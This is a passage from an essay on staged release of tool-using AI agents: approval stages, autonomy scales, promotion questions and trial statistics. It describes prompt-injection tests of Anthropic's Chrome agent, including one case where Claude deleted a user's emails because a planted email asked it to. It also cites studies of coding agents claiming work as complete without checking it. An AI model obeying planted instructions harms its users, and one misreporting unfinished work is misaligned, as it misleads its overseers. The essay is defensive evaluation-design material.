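A working write path is little evidence that the agent chose the right thing to write. GitHub lists a green tick, the expected outputs and an error-free log as signs of success, but an agent that labels the wrong bug report can produce the tick and the clean log too. A refund tool given another customer's valid order number will work as designed but refund the wrong person. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* reports that when a tool received a wrong value in the right format, agents failed two thirds of the tasks they would otherwise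 have solved. Agents rarely repeated the call with the correct value, and format checks didn't help because the format was correct.

The copy also has none of the original's users, so a customer-service agent can send 500 messages to test addresses without getting an angry reply.

### Real actions, with and without approval

Per-action approval is the first stage in which the agent's actions are meant to have real effects. The agent's tools work on live systems, but software outside the model holds each action until a person accepts it. In Sure's example, an agent is asked to pay a supplier $75,000, and company policy requires extra approval above $50,000. The agent can prepare the payment, but the software must not send it until that extra approval has been given.

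Accepted actions are carried out, so suppliers answer the agent's emails and its plan matches what has actually happened, at least until a reviewer rejects something. The operator can learn how people react, whether accepted actions have the effects the reviewer expected, and how often reviewers reject or correct a proposal. The operator can't learn directly what the agent would do unchecked, and reviewers may miss some errors. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, warn that disengaged users may approve actions without much care. They also note that an agent that decides when to ask may struggle to tell which actions are consequential. Software that holds every action of a given type for review avoids this second problem.

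The operator can then remove the reviewer for small, reversible actions. The shop might let its agent move a delivery date until the parcel leaves the warehouse, while the software blocks every other change to the order. This stage can show how often the agent picks a wrong date when nobody checks first. It can also show whether the errors are reversible in practice, which depends on staff noticing them before the parcel leaves.

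Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. Their best example is Narya, an earlier system without a language model. It predicts which physical machines are about to fail and chooses from a small set of actions to protect the virtual machines (computers simulated in software) running on them. Its developers compared outcomes in production over fifteen months. Zhao and colleagues consider this evidence strong because the set of actions and the safety conditions were narrow.

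They found much less evidence about systems built on language models. Of the 22 they audited, 14 gave advice or analysed data supplied to them, six could also choose which data to read, and only two, Nissist and STRATUS, could make changes without a new human decision. Nissist had a user study with 20 engineers and five incidents, while STRATUS had results only from test environments. None of the 22 worked at the level in between, where an agent acts after a person approves the action. The literature on service operations therefore offers little evidence about what operators learn from per-action approval.

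Success with small actions doesn't show that an agent can handle larger ones. A request for a $400 refund is more likely than a $15 request to involve several items, a dispute or an attempt at fraud. If actions are irreversible, an operator who measures the failure rate by counting failures has to accept some that nobody can repair.

The operator may therefore decide to keep the approval requirement permanently. Sure writes that companies should never delegate certain actions to an agent. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) advises smaller companies not to begin with autonomous high-value payments, legal commitments or employment decisions. Requiring a person's approval for every contract an agent signs can be the right final stage for that action.

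### What scales of autonomy leave out

Most published scales of agent autonomy describe their levels in much more detail than the conditions for moving between them, which limits their use as release plans. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for the remote control of undersea equipment.

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the agent's work step by step, while an observer can only watch and use an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice that developers make separately from the agent's capability and tools. For example, they say an agent that can use only a calculator may still be highly autonomous if it runs continuously without supervision. An agent's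 level therefore doesn't determine what its actions can change. The calculator agent could do far less harm than a less autonomous agent that has access to a bank account and checks with its user on half of its payments.

They also propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to show that the agent behaves at that level and no higher, and would have to renew the certificate when the agent gets a new tool or environment. The certificate would cap the agent's autonomy, but they don't specify what record would justify a higher cap.

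Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's level by running it on a set of tasks without help, then adding user involvement until it reaches a chosen success rate. If that rate is 95%, an agent that succeeds alone in 95% of tasks would count as fully autonomous, whatever it did in the other 5%. Those failures may matter most to an operator deciding what the agent may change in the real world.

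CAGE-1 does attach conditions to some levels. It advises most companies to begin with agents that only retrieve information or that need approval before they act. High-risk agents that act within set limits, or run whole workflows, should first pass a formal evaluation. The evaluation puts the agent through prepared scenarios, including outdated information and missing approvals, and scores the controls around it, such as whether software enforces company policy when the agent acts. These requirements are sensible, but they concern the controls and the scenarios more than the agent's record at the level below. Koch and Wellbrock's conditions are even looser. On their scale from 0 to 5, an agent may handle standard cases by itself "after stable metrics and governance", but the table doesn't specify which metrics or how stable they should be.

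Zhao and colleagues come closest to a rule for promotion. They rank a system by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. Separately, they rank the ways of evaluating it, from static data through replay, sandboxes and shadow mode to limited use in production. No claim may go beyond the highest level of evaluation completed, so a perfect sandbox score can't by itself justify access to production. Promotion should depend on the authority the system has already exercised, however capable its model is. Only repeated evidence from shadow mode and limited production use should justify letting it act alone within fixed bounds.

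Under this proposal, a review comes before any increase in the agent's access. The review establishes which tools can change anything, how the agent expresses uncertainty, what would trigger a reversal, and which evaluation supports the request for more access. Every increase remains revocable.

A rule that bases promotion on the authority an agent has already exercised is circular if taken literally, because the agent can't build a record of acting alone until somebody lets it act alone. Zhao and colleagues deal with this by making the first grant very narrow, such as one reversible action on a small part of the service. A good record there supports allowing the same action on a larger part. But the first unattended action always goes beyond the direct evidence, so the operator has to limit its possible damage by other means, such as a cap. The survey lists the kinds of evidence a promotion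 needs, but not how many trials would be enough.

### Different stages for different actions

A single access level for a whole agent can be too low for some actions and too high for others. If the shop's agent is good at adding notes to orders but has never sent an email, a low level makes employees approve harmless notes, and a high level lets the agent write to customers without any evidence that it should. The shop can avoid this by setting access separately for each type of action. The agent could add notes unattended, need approval for each refund, draft emails in shadow mode, and have no tool for deleting accounts. Zhao and colleagues similarly expect higher authority to consist of many narrow permissions rather than a single universal one.

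Existing software can control which of an agent's actions take effect. GitHub lets the author of a workflow switch the preview on or off for each type of output, so the agent's comments can appear on the live project while its pull requests remain previews. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes software that checks each proposed action against written rules and allows it, denies it or sends it to a person. A rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it. Actions that match no rule or lack required evidence, such as a current change approval, go to a person.

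In a test on 60,000 synthetic cases that the researchers had labelled in advance, the software reached the correct decision in 98.9% and never allowed an action that it should have stopped. On a separate set of 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulation, rule-based software was more cautious than the two people who judged the same cases. Software of this kind can apply an operator's decisions reliably, but the operator still has to decide which stage each action qualifies for.

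Setting access separately for each action can also cause problems, because actions in one task depend on each other. If comments are live but pull requests are previews, an agent might tell a user that it has submitted a fix when it has only previewed one. GitHub lets an agent make one output conditional on the success of another, which should prevent this if the agent declares the dependency.

Some tools allow too many types of action to assign each to its own stage. An agent with a logged-in browser can read a page, send a message or close an account, and software that monitors only clicks may not be able to distinguish these actions before they happen. If the operator can't restrict what the login permits, they should keep the whole browser at the stage for the most harmful action it allows.

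## How to state the question a stage must answer

Once an operator has chosen the action an agent might be allowed next, somebody has to say what evidence would justify allowing it. The question for the stage should be precise enough that two people who agree on the results must also give the same answer, or agree that they don't know yet. "Is the agent ready?" is too vague, because one person may be thinking of ordinary customers and the other of fraudsters, or one may tolerate a weekly error that the other wouldn't.

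### The parts of a named question

A question that evidence can settle has six parts:

- the action the agent would be allowed to take
- the tasks and users the action is for
- the operating conditions, meaning the model version, tools, running time and human review
- the failure to count
- the threshold, or how often that failure may happen
- the decision that follows from yes, no and not yet known

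Here are two vague questions rewritten in this form, with invented thresholds:

| Part | "Is the delivery agent ready?" | "Is the email agent secure?" |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Move a delivery date without review | Reply to a supplier without review |
| Tasks and users | Orders of one parcel, any customer | Questions about existing orders, known suppliers |
| Operating conditions | Current model, order database only, five minutes per request, staff audit a sample each evening | Current model, email and price list, no browser, one message per run, staff audit a sample each evening |
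| Failure | The new date differs from the one the customer asked for | The agent obeys an instruction that an attacker planted in an email |
| Threshold | Fewer than 1 in 200 changes | Fewer than 1 in 100 planted emails, and no disclosure of prices |
| If yes | Remove review for these changes | Remove review for these replies |
| If no | Keep review and fix the cause | Keep review and take away the price list |
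| If not yet known | Keep review and collect more cases | Keep review and commission more attacks |

The definition of a failure can change the answer even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 893 episodes in which a coding agent edited code for a developer, and counted how often the agent stopped without checking its work after the last edit. The share fell from 42.1% under their first set of rules to 25.1% under their fourth. The early rules had missed checks that didn't look like formal tests, such as opening the edited page in a browser. An operator who required a rate below 30% would have refused to promote the agent under the first rules and promoted it under the fourth.

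A threshold should reflect how much harm the operator can accept. If the shop moves 2,000 delivery dates a month, an error rate of 1 in 200 means ten parcels arriving on the wrong day, and staff can apologise to ten customers. An apology would not make up for ten leaked price lists. The team should set the threshold before the stage begins, because once it has seen three wrong dates in 400, it will be tempted to decide that three is acceptable.

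The plan also needs a rule for inconclusive results. Without one, a team with a launch date can easily treat "no failures so far" as a yes. Collecting less data would then make it easier to move to the next stage, since a failure is less likely to turn up in 20 cases than in 2,000. If access stays where it is until the question is answered, collecting less data no longer helps the team advance.

### Seven subjects for questions

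Most questions about an agent's access fall under one of seven subjects. For the delivery agent they might be:

| Subject | Example | Where the evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of decisions | How often does the agent pick a date the customer didn't ask for? | Replay, shadow mode |
| Operation of the write path | Does each change reach the courier exactly once? | Write test |
| Staying within authorisation | Does the agent ever alter an order nobody asked it to alter? | Tests with tempting shortcuts, logs of every request |
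| Resistance to manipulation | How often does planted text make the agent redirect a parcel? | Deliberate attacks |
| Human review | What share of wrong proposals do reviewers reject? | Deliberate errors slipped in among real proposals |
| Undoing damage | Can staff restore the right date before the parcel leaves? | Repair drills |
| Effects at scale | Do the agent's changes overload some delivery days? | Gradual increase in volume |

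A good answer on one subject can't replace an answer on another, because the failures arise in different cases. An archive of honest requests contains few attacks, so an agent can do very well on it and still be easy to manipulate. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* gives an example from the AI company's tests of its Claude model in a web browser. Claude had no technical trouble deleting the user's emails, but it did so without asking for confirmation, after an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons.

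An agent can also get the right result by doing something it isn't authorized to do, such as using a manager's saved login to change a locked order. A test that only counts wrong dates would record that as a success.

Results from a stage with human review are easy to misread because they combine the agent's performance with the reviewers'. If an agent gets 5% of dates wrong and reviewers catch four out of five of those errors, 1% of customers get a wrong date. If a better agent gets 1% wrong and reviewers catch none, 1% of customers still get a wrong date. Removing review would increase the errors that reach customers fivefold for the first agent and make no difference for the second, so the shop has to measure separately what share of errors the reviewers catch.

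Some problems arise at scale even when every decision is correct. Suppose 300 customers ask to move their parcels to Friday and the agent makes each change correctly, but the Friday van holds only 200. A stage with ten customers would not reveal the problem, however closely the shop examined each change.

The operator doesn't need all seven answers before every promotion. Removing the reviewer makes the questions about decisions, manipulation and repairs urgent, but last month's write test still counts if the tool hasn't changed. The answer to one question can also change the threshold for another. For instance, the shop can accept more wrong dates if staff can reliably correct them before the parcel leaves.

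### The precedent of drug trials

Drug developers have long used successive trials to answer different questions. US rules, set out in eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, generally divide the testing of a new drug in people into three phases, which usually run in sequence but may overlap. According to the Merck Manuals, phase 1 involves 20 to 80 healthy volunteers and establishes basic safety and the blood levels that different doses produce. Phase 2 involves up to 100 people who have the disorder or might develop it, and assesses the drug's effectiveness, side effects and suitable dose range. Phase 3 involves 300 to 30,000 people with the disorder, confirms the best dosage and compares the drug with existing medicines, a placebo (an inactive treatment) or both.

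A drug that passes phase 1 may be safe but useless, and promising phase 2 results often don't lead to approval. MedShadow, drawing on the FDA (the US drug regulator), reports that 25–30% of drugs move on from phase 3.

Each phase of a drug trial also gives researchers the information they need to design the next. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) states that phase 1 should yield enough information about the drug's behaviour in the body to permit well-controlled phase 2 studies. An agent's operator can plan stages the same way. For example, a stage in which each action needs approval shows how large customers' refunds usually are, which helps the operator choose a refund cap for the stage without approval.

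The FDA considers whether a later trial can answer its question. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), it reviews phase 1 proposals mainly for safety, but for phases 2 and 3 it also assesses the trial's scientific quality and whether the data could meet the standards for approval. In its commentary on the rules, the FDA discusses a power to halt a phase 2 or 3 trial whose plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". A shadow-mode stage meant to find out how suppliers react to an agent's emails would fail that check, because suppliers never receive the emails.

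Operators could also borrow the comparison in phase 3 and set the threshold relative to the people or software now doing the work, provided that the agent's errors aren't of a worse kind. An agent that gets 2% of delivery dates wrong looks poor if employees get 0.5% wrong on similar orders, but good if they get 4% wrong.

The analogy with drug trials has limits. Researchers normally test the same active substance in each phase, whereas Anthropic changed the default model in its browser agent twice in the first two months. Agents also face attackers who, unlike bacteria evolving resistance to a drug, can read about a defence, try hundreds of emails against it and keep the one that works. A measured attack rate may therefore hold only until somebody finds a better attack.

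### Anthropic's browser agent

Claude in Chrome is an extension for Google's browser that lets Claude read pages, click and fill in forms. In August 2025, Anthropic gave it to 1,000 subscribers to Max, one of its paid plans. The company asked for trusted testers without safety-critical or otherwise sensitive setups, and blocked Claude from several categories of website, including financial services. Claude normally asked users before taking high-risk actions such as making purchases. An experimental autonomous mode relaxed this requirement but kept some safeguards for the most sensitive actions.

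Anthropic had already tested the agent against prompt injection, using 123 test cases that covered 29 attack scenarios. In autonomous mode, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded without the new defences and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific kinds of attack, such as instructions in invisible form fields, the defences reduced the success rate from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic wanted to get these percentages "much closer to zero" before making the agent more widely available.

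That phrase gives a direction but no threshold, so readers had to judge the 11.2% figure for themselves. The programmer Simon Willison called it "a catastrophic failure rate", while Anthropic considered it a meaningful improvement on its earlier agent, which operated a computer through screenshots. The figure is a share of deliberate attacks, not of browsing sessions. The harm to users also depends on how often they encounter an attack, which the announcement does not estimate.

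Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) and its later announcement of general availability show how access widened:

| Date | Who had access | Some of the new powers | Attack success rate in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Reading, clicking and navigating | 11.2% |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks that continue when the user switches tabs | None |
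| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waiting list | Work across several tabs | None |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks, and approved plans carried out without further permission | 1.4% to 2.4%, depending on the model |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans | Repeating recorded workflows | None |
| 2026 | General availability on all paid plans | Automatic approval of actions that a classifier judges safe | 0% to 0.3% on a harder test, for the newest models |

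When Anthropic moved from a research preview to a beta release in November, it cited test results, writing that the improvements "have informed our decision." Its new test used an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. With the original safeguards, attacks on the older model, Sonnet 4, succeeded 10.7% of the time. With improved safeguards, the rate was 2.0% for Sonnet 4 and 1.4% for the new Opus 4.5. This is good evidence of progress because Anthropic ran the old and new versions against the same attacker.

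The other steps in 2025 were less closely tied to evidence. Anthropic increased the number of users tenfold after three weeks without giving a new attack rate in the release notes, and its only explanation for the December expansion was "months of real-world testing". None of these announcements includes a rate that would have allowed or prevented the next step. Anthropic may have had internal criteria, but it had promised only to expand gradually as its safeguards and confidence improved, so outsiders can't tell whether an attack rate of 5% in November would have delayed the next step.

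The November result also shows why a threshold needs a description of the attacker. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that Anthropic later retired its first test because no attack succeeded against its newest models. It replaced the test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find weaknesses. Against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025, 16.7% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 1.4% on the first test. Anthropic had also changed its grading and turned on the model's extended thinking, so the difference isn't due to the attacks alone. Still, Opus 4.5 would have passed a 2% threshold on the first test and failed it on the second.

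It seems better for the question to specify the attackers' resources than a permanent list of attacks. A permanent list would make results comparable, but developers would gradually fit their defences to it. For the step to 10,000 users, Anthropic could have asked whether professional attackers with two weeks and full knowledge of the defences could make the agent delete or disclose anything in more than 2% of attempts. It could then have expanded access if the rate was clearly below 2%, and otherwise kept the group at 1,000.

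Anthropic's published attack rates came from its own tests, which it could have run without pilot users. Anthropic said it needed the pilot because internal testing can't reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the way malicious content appears in practice. Good questions for the pilot would therefore have been how often users encountered an attack and how often they confirmed an action they should have refused. The published rates can't answer the second question because Anthropic ran its August tests in autonomous mode. Anthropic also gave the agent new powers at almost every step, which made the cause of any new problem harder to trace.

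### Soei's evidence for each level

Khan and Kumar K S, who work at Intel, propose conditions for promoting coding agents in advance. Soei is their design for a system that records what an agent does and compares its claims of finished work with independent evidence. They define five levels of autonomy, each with the evidence an agent would need for a given class of task:

| Level | What the agent may do | Main evidence required |
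|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | None |
| L1 | Edit files in a workspace | Records that separate attempted edits from successful ones, and a report to the user on how often work ends unchecked |
| L2 | Edit without approval at each step | Every claim of completion is verified or flagged, the rate of unchecked work is within a target, and no credentials leak into the records |
| L3 | Run several sessions that build on each other's work | Every hand-off is traceable to an exact file version, and the share of verified claims meets a target |
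| L4 | Merge and deploy code within a set policy | Signed records of origin, results checked against independent tests, a replayable log and automatic revocation if performance gets worse |

Some targets are specific enough to justify refusing an agent a level. For L3, Khan and Kumar K S propose that at least 95% of an agent's claims of completion should be backed by a check. In the sessions they studied, the agent marked 322 items complete after editing, but only 136 of them (42.2%) had a check between the edit and the claim, so the agent would fall well short of L3.

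Khan and Kumar K S propose these levels but don't report using them to grant or withhold access. Their baseline comes from 45 sessions by one developer with one coding product. The prototype records that a check ran but not whether it passed, so a score of 95% would show that the agent usually tests its work, not that the work is correct. They plan to record outcomes too, which they consider necessary from L2 upwards.

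Much of the listed evidence also concerns whether work is finished and who did it, but none of the five levels requires a test of resistance to manipulation. An agent could therefore meet every L4 condition and still obey an instruction planted in a bug report.

### Leaving room for surprises

A possible objection to named questions is that a team may overlook problems the questions don't cover. If the shop's staff count only wrong delivery dates, they may not notice that the agent has begun promising customers discounts. This is a real danger. For example, OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured.

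Anthropic's attack rates also left out at least one kind of problem. Shrivastava's *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix* reports security researchers' claim that a flaw in the extension let other browser add-ons misuse Claude's abilities. A test of malicious text on web pages probably would not find such a flaw. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* now gives an attack success rate below 0.08% on one internal test, but warns that new attacks may emerge that its evaluations didn't cover.

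Researchers use drug trials to answer specific questions and to look more broadly for harm. In phase 3, they test whether a drug is effective and collect information about side effects that didn't appear in earlier phases. Biotility explains that safety information still can't be complete when a drug is approved, so the FDA continues to review reports of problems afterwards.

Each stage of an agent's release therefore needs some open-ended observation as well. The shop could have an employee read 20 complete runs a week, chosen at random, including runs that seemed to succeed. It could also ask customers and warehouse staff what has surprised them. Reading individual runs can reveal counting mistakes that totals hide. Khan's rules, for example, had counted copying a script to another computer as a check that the script worked. He found the error only by reading the raw sequence of actions,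 and writes that he would not have seen it in the overall rates.

Before the stage begins, the operator also needs to write a rule for handling unexpected findings. Under a workable rule, the operator might suspend the type of action involved if the finding could be serious, and give a named person two days to classify the finding. If it fits the existing definition of a failure, the operator counts it. If it is a new kind of harm, the operator writes a question about it and postpones any promotion that could make the harm more frequent or severe. If it is harmless, the named person records why, and any suspended action resumes.

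The rule should allow an unexpected harm to stop a promotion, even if the agent has met every threshold. It shouldn't grant a promotion because of an unexpected success, since a team that searches through hundreds of runs will nearly always find something the agent did well. If the delivery agent turns out to be good at calming angry customers, the shop can test that in a later stage, with its own failures to count and its own threshold.

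## How much evidence a promotion needs

A shop that sets a threshold such as "fewer than 1 wrong refund in 100" also has to decide how many refunds to check before concluding that its agent meets it. An agent that doesn't meet the threshold can still have a clean record by luck, but this becomes less likely with more trials. A trial is one task or action that somebody has scored as a success or a failure.

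### What a clean record rules out

An agent that fails each independent trial with probability p has a (1 − p)^n chance of a clean record over n trials. For 20 trials, that chance is only about 1% if p is 20%, but it is 36% if p is 5%, so a clean record would not rule out a 5% failure rate.

An operator who wants 95% confidence rules out every failure rate that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the upper bound:

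(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives upper bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. An operator needs 299 clean trials to bring the bound below 1%.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the formula to types of agent action and points out that ten clean runs are too few to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. That doesn't make such a high failure rate likely. If all failure rates seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance of a failure on the eleventh run would be 1 in 12, or about 8%. But an operator about to remove a safeguard needs to know which failure rates the evidence hasn't ruled out.

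If employees review the refunds, the shop has to score what the agent proposed before anybody corrected it.

### Good agents that fail the test

A test that demands a perfect record will often turn away a good agent. The shop can tolerate a failure or two and still bound the rate at 1% if it runs more trials. With one failure it needs 473 trials, because an agent with a true rate of 1% would do that well only 5% of the time:

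0.99^473 + 473 × 0.01 × 0.99^472 ≈ 0.05

With two failures it needs 628. The following table shows how often agents with different true failure rates would pass each test:

| Rule for passing | True rate 1% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in 299 trials | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| At most one in 473 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| At most two in 628 | 5% | 39% | 97% |

All three rules are equally strict with an agent that fails 1% of the time. But the 299-trial rule also refuses 78% of agents that fail 0.5% of the time, and 26% of those that fail 0.1% of the time. A refusal therefore doesn't show that an agent is bad, and a team that knows this may be tempted to ignore the result. If the shop expects a good agent to fail about once in 1,000 trials, it may prefer to run 473 trials from the start.

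The 5% in the table is also not the share of promoted agents that are bad. Suppose 100 agents take the 299-trial test, and 80 of them fail 1% of trials while the other 20 fail 0.1%. About four of the worse agents and 15 of the better ones will pass, so about a fifth of the promoted agents will be bad. This share depends on which agents reach the gate, so a pass is more trustworthy when earlier stages have removed poor agents.

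Comparing two agents takes even more data. *Physical AI* estimates that a test needs about 356 independent trials of each agent to detect a difference between success rates of 60% and 70% 80% of the time. By the same kind of calculation, distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes roughly 4,700 trials of each. A shop that wants to show that its agent makes half as many mistakes as its employees may need months of refund data.

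### Extending a test after a failure

Suppose the shop has chosen the 299-trial test and the agent fails once, on trial 212. Somebody points out that one failure in 473 would also have been acceptable. The team runs another 174 trials, sees no more failures and promotes the agent.

Either rule alone would pass an agent with a true rate of 1% about 5% of the time. But this team gives the agent two chances. It can pass with 299 clean trials, or with exactly one failure in the first 299 and none in the next 174. The probability of passing is therefore:

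0.99^299 + (299 × 0.01 × 0.99^298) × 0.99^174 ≈ 0.050 + 0.026 = 0.076

The chance of promoting the agent has risen from 5% to about 7.6%. If the team is also willing to extend to 628 trials after a second failure, the chance is about 9.3%. A team that was always willing to extend would be certain to promote the agent eventually, because at some point its record would look good enough by chance.

The shop can allow an extension if it plans for one before the stage begins. For example, it could promote the agent if it completes 368 trials without a failure. If exactly one of those trials fails, the shop could extend the stage to 497 trials in total and promote the agent if it doesn't fail again. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% passes this test 5% of the time. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% passes 92% of the time, usually after 368 trials.

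### Tests that allow repeated looks

A sequential test lets the operator check the results after every trial and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. One kind uses a running score to compare two possible failure rates, such as 0.1% and 1%. The score starts at 1. After each success, the operator multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, because an agent with the lower failure rate is slightly more likely to succeed. After each failure, the operator multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. The agent passes if the score reaches 20.

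If the agent's true failure rate is 1% or more, the expected value of this score never rises above its starting value of 1. A theorem in probability then implies that the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the operator checks it.

Without any failures, the score reaches 20 after 332 trials, only 33 more than the fixed test requires. Each failure sets the agent back by about 255 trials. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time needs about 445 trials on average. One that fails 0.5% of the time may never pass, so the shop should also set a maximum number of trials, after which it leaves access unchanged.

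*Physical AI* describes a sequential test for comparing robot-control programs in 10 to 50 trials. The test needed up to 32% fewer trials for the same accuracy.

Stopping a test early to refuse a promotion is always safe, since it can't help a bad agent pass. The 299-trial test can end in refusal at the first failure. An agent that fails 5% of the time will usually fail at least once within a few dozen trials.

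### Why similar trials count for less

The calculations so far assume that trials are independent, but many of an agent's tasks resemble each other. If ten refund requests concern the same faulty kettle, an agent that misreads the returns policy for kettles may get all ten wrong.

Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, which is 0 if outcomes within a group are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. For n trials in groups of m with correlation ρ, the number of independent trials that would carry the same information is approximately n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). With 300 trials in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, this is

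300 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 300 / 3.7 ≈ 81.

With no failures in 81 independent trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3.6%, whereas the shop might have reported 1%. To match 300 independent trials, the shop would need about 1,110 tasks in groups of ten, or only 300 tasks drawn from unrelated customers and products.

The shop usually won't know the correlation, and a clean record has no failures to estimate it from. A cautious solution is to count each group as one trial. Thirty clean groups then give an upper bound of 9.5% on the share of groups that contain a failure. Lonkar likewise recommends sampling whole users or sessions when the tasks within each are related.

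Dependence also makes AI companies' reports of zero failures hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines several such reports. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted challenge tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and a report on Google's Gemini allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task. None of these counts can be used directly in the formula as the number of independent trials. If a company reports 0% without a count or a rounding rule, readers can't be sure that there were no failures. The reports were selected because they contained zero or near-zero results, so they don't show how common the problem is.

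The same caution applies to the 16,600 malicious emails that OpenAI used to test Dots, none of which succeeded. If they were independent samples of the attacks users will face, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.018%. If they were variations on 50 techniques, the cautious count would be 50 trials, and the bound would be 5.8%.

### Testing many versions with an imperfect judge

When an agent fails a test, its developers usually change it and try again. If five versions each have a true failure rate of 1% and take the 299-trial test separately, there is a 22% chance that at least one passes. Keeping the overall chance at 5% means allowing each version a 1% chance of passing by luck, which raises the requirement from 299 trials without a failure to 459.

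*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) deals with the related choice of which AI answers an organisation should release without human review. Experts score answers from a pilot, and the method tests all the candidate release rules together. Among the rules that meet the organisation's error limit, it selects the one with the highest estimated share of automated answers. The guarantee bounds the probability that the selected rule exceeds the error limit, so it accounts for the search across candidate rules. The experts have to score answers that the rules would release, because the error rate among all answers could be quite different.

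Lonkar's proposal covers an agent that keeps suggesting changes to itself. The operator freezes each new version and gives it and the current version the same n fresh tasks. Each version receives a score from 0 to 1 on every task. If d is the average improvement and e is the allowed chance of error, a lower bound on the true improvement is

d − √(2 ln(1/e) / n).

This formula, known as a Hoeffding bound, works for any pattern of scores within the range, but it does assume independent tasks.

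The judge that assigns the scores may also be biased. For instance, a language model may prefer the new version's writing style even though its work is no better. Lonkar therefore compares the judge with a more trusted procedure, such as human scoring without knowledge of which version did the work. This uses m separate tasks. If w is the average amount by which the judge overrates the improvement, and c is another allowed chance of error, the operator also subtracts

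w + √(8 ln(1/c) / m).

The new version passes only if the remaining improvement exceeds a preset margin on at least one main objective. It must also stay within a set tolerance of a fixed reference version on every protected ability, so that small losses don't accumulate unnoticed over many updates. Finally, it must pass all mandatory checks, such as limits on its tool permissions, regardless of its scores.

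To allow for many candidates, Lonkar gives each new one a smaller share of the total error budget α. With R measures, each of the two bounds for candidate j receives 3α / (π²j²R). These shares never add up to more than α, however many candidates the agent proposes. But the sample sizes are large. In Lonkar's example, with a 5% budget, three measures and a true effect 0.1 above the required level, the first candidate needs 84,564 scored observations per measure and the tenth needs 158,247.

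A version that passes would next enter a limited live trial. The operator could restrict its traffic, users, tools, number of tool calls, data, running time and spending. Before the trial, the operator would decide what counts as success, what would stop the trial and who has the authority to stop it. The agent would not be allowed to change itself during the trial, because the operator would then be observing a different version from the one that passed. Lonkar also warns against repeatedly checking the results with a formula designed for a single check.

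Lonkar's computer simulations each covered 3,000 campaigns of ten candidate updates. When the simulated judge overrated improvements by 0.25, a rule that didn't correct for this bias accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 campaigns. The corrected rule accepted no harmful updates, but with 5,000 observations in each sample, it accepted only 53% to 76% of the helpful ones. When Lonkar simulated a correction based on unrepresentative tasks, which made the judge look less biased than it was, the corrected rule accepted a harmful update in every campaign.

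Lonkar never ran the live trial or used the rule on a real agent. The simulations are good evidence that an unchecked judge can defeat an otherwise careful test. They don't show that operators could afford the proposed sample sizes or find that many independent tasks. Lonkar recommends handling rare catastrophes separately, with hard constraints or limits on how often they occur, because an average score can hide them.

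### Why counting cannot rule out rare catastrophes

By the 3/n rule, an operator needs about 3 million clean trials to bound a failure rate at one in a million. The same problem arose earlier with driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they were as safe as human drivers. Crashes in the United States were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to bound their rate at that level with 95% confidence. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

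That is the best case, with no deaths. To estimate a death rate of 1.09 to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Kalra and Paddock note that safety gets harder to measure as the cars get safer. They found that a few million miles could be enough to measure injury and crash rates, because injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths.

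The distance also depends on the benchmark. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, used a different one, "Vision Zero", and concluded that millions of miles would be enough in the United States and China. But Sweden, where human drivers already had very few fatal crashes, would need 1.9 billion miles.

The driverless-taxi company Waymo has since come close to RAND's figure, with 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. By its own analysis, it had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on the same routes, or about three instead of 58. This is strong evidence about serious crashes, but Waymo's summary gives no separate rate for deaths. Waymo collected this evidence while carrying passengers. It uses other means to decide whether software is ready for release, including a safety case, a structured argument supported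 by many kinds of test.

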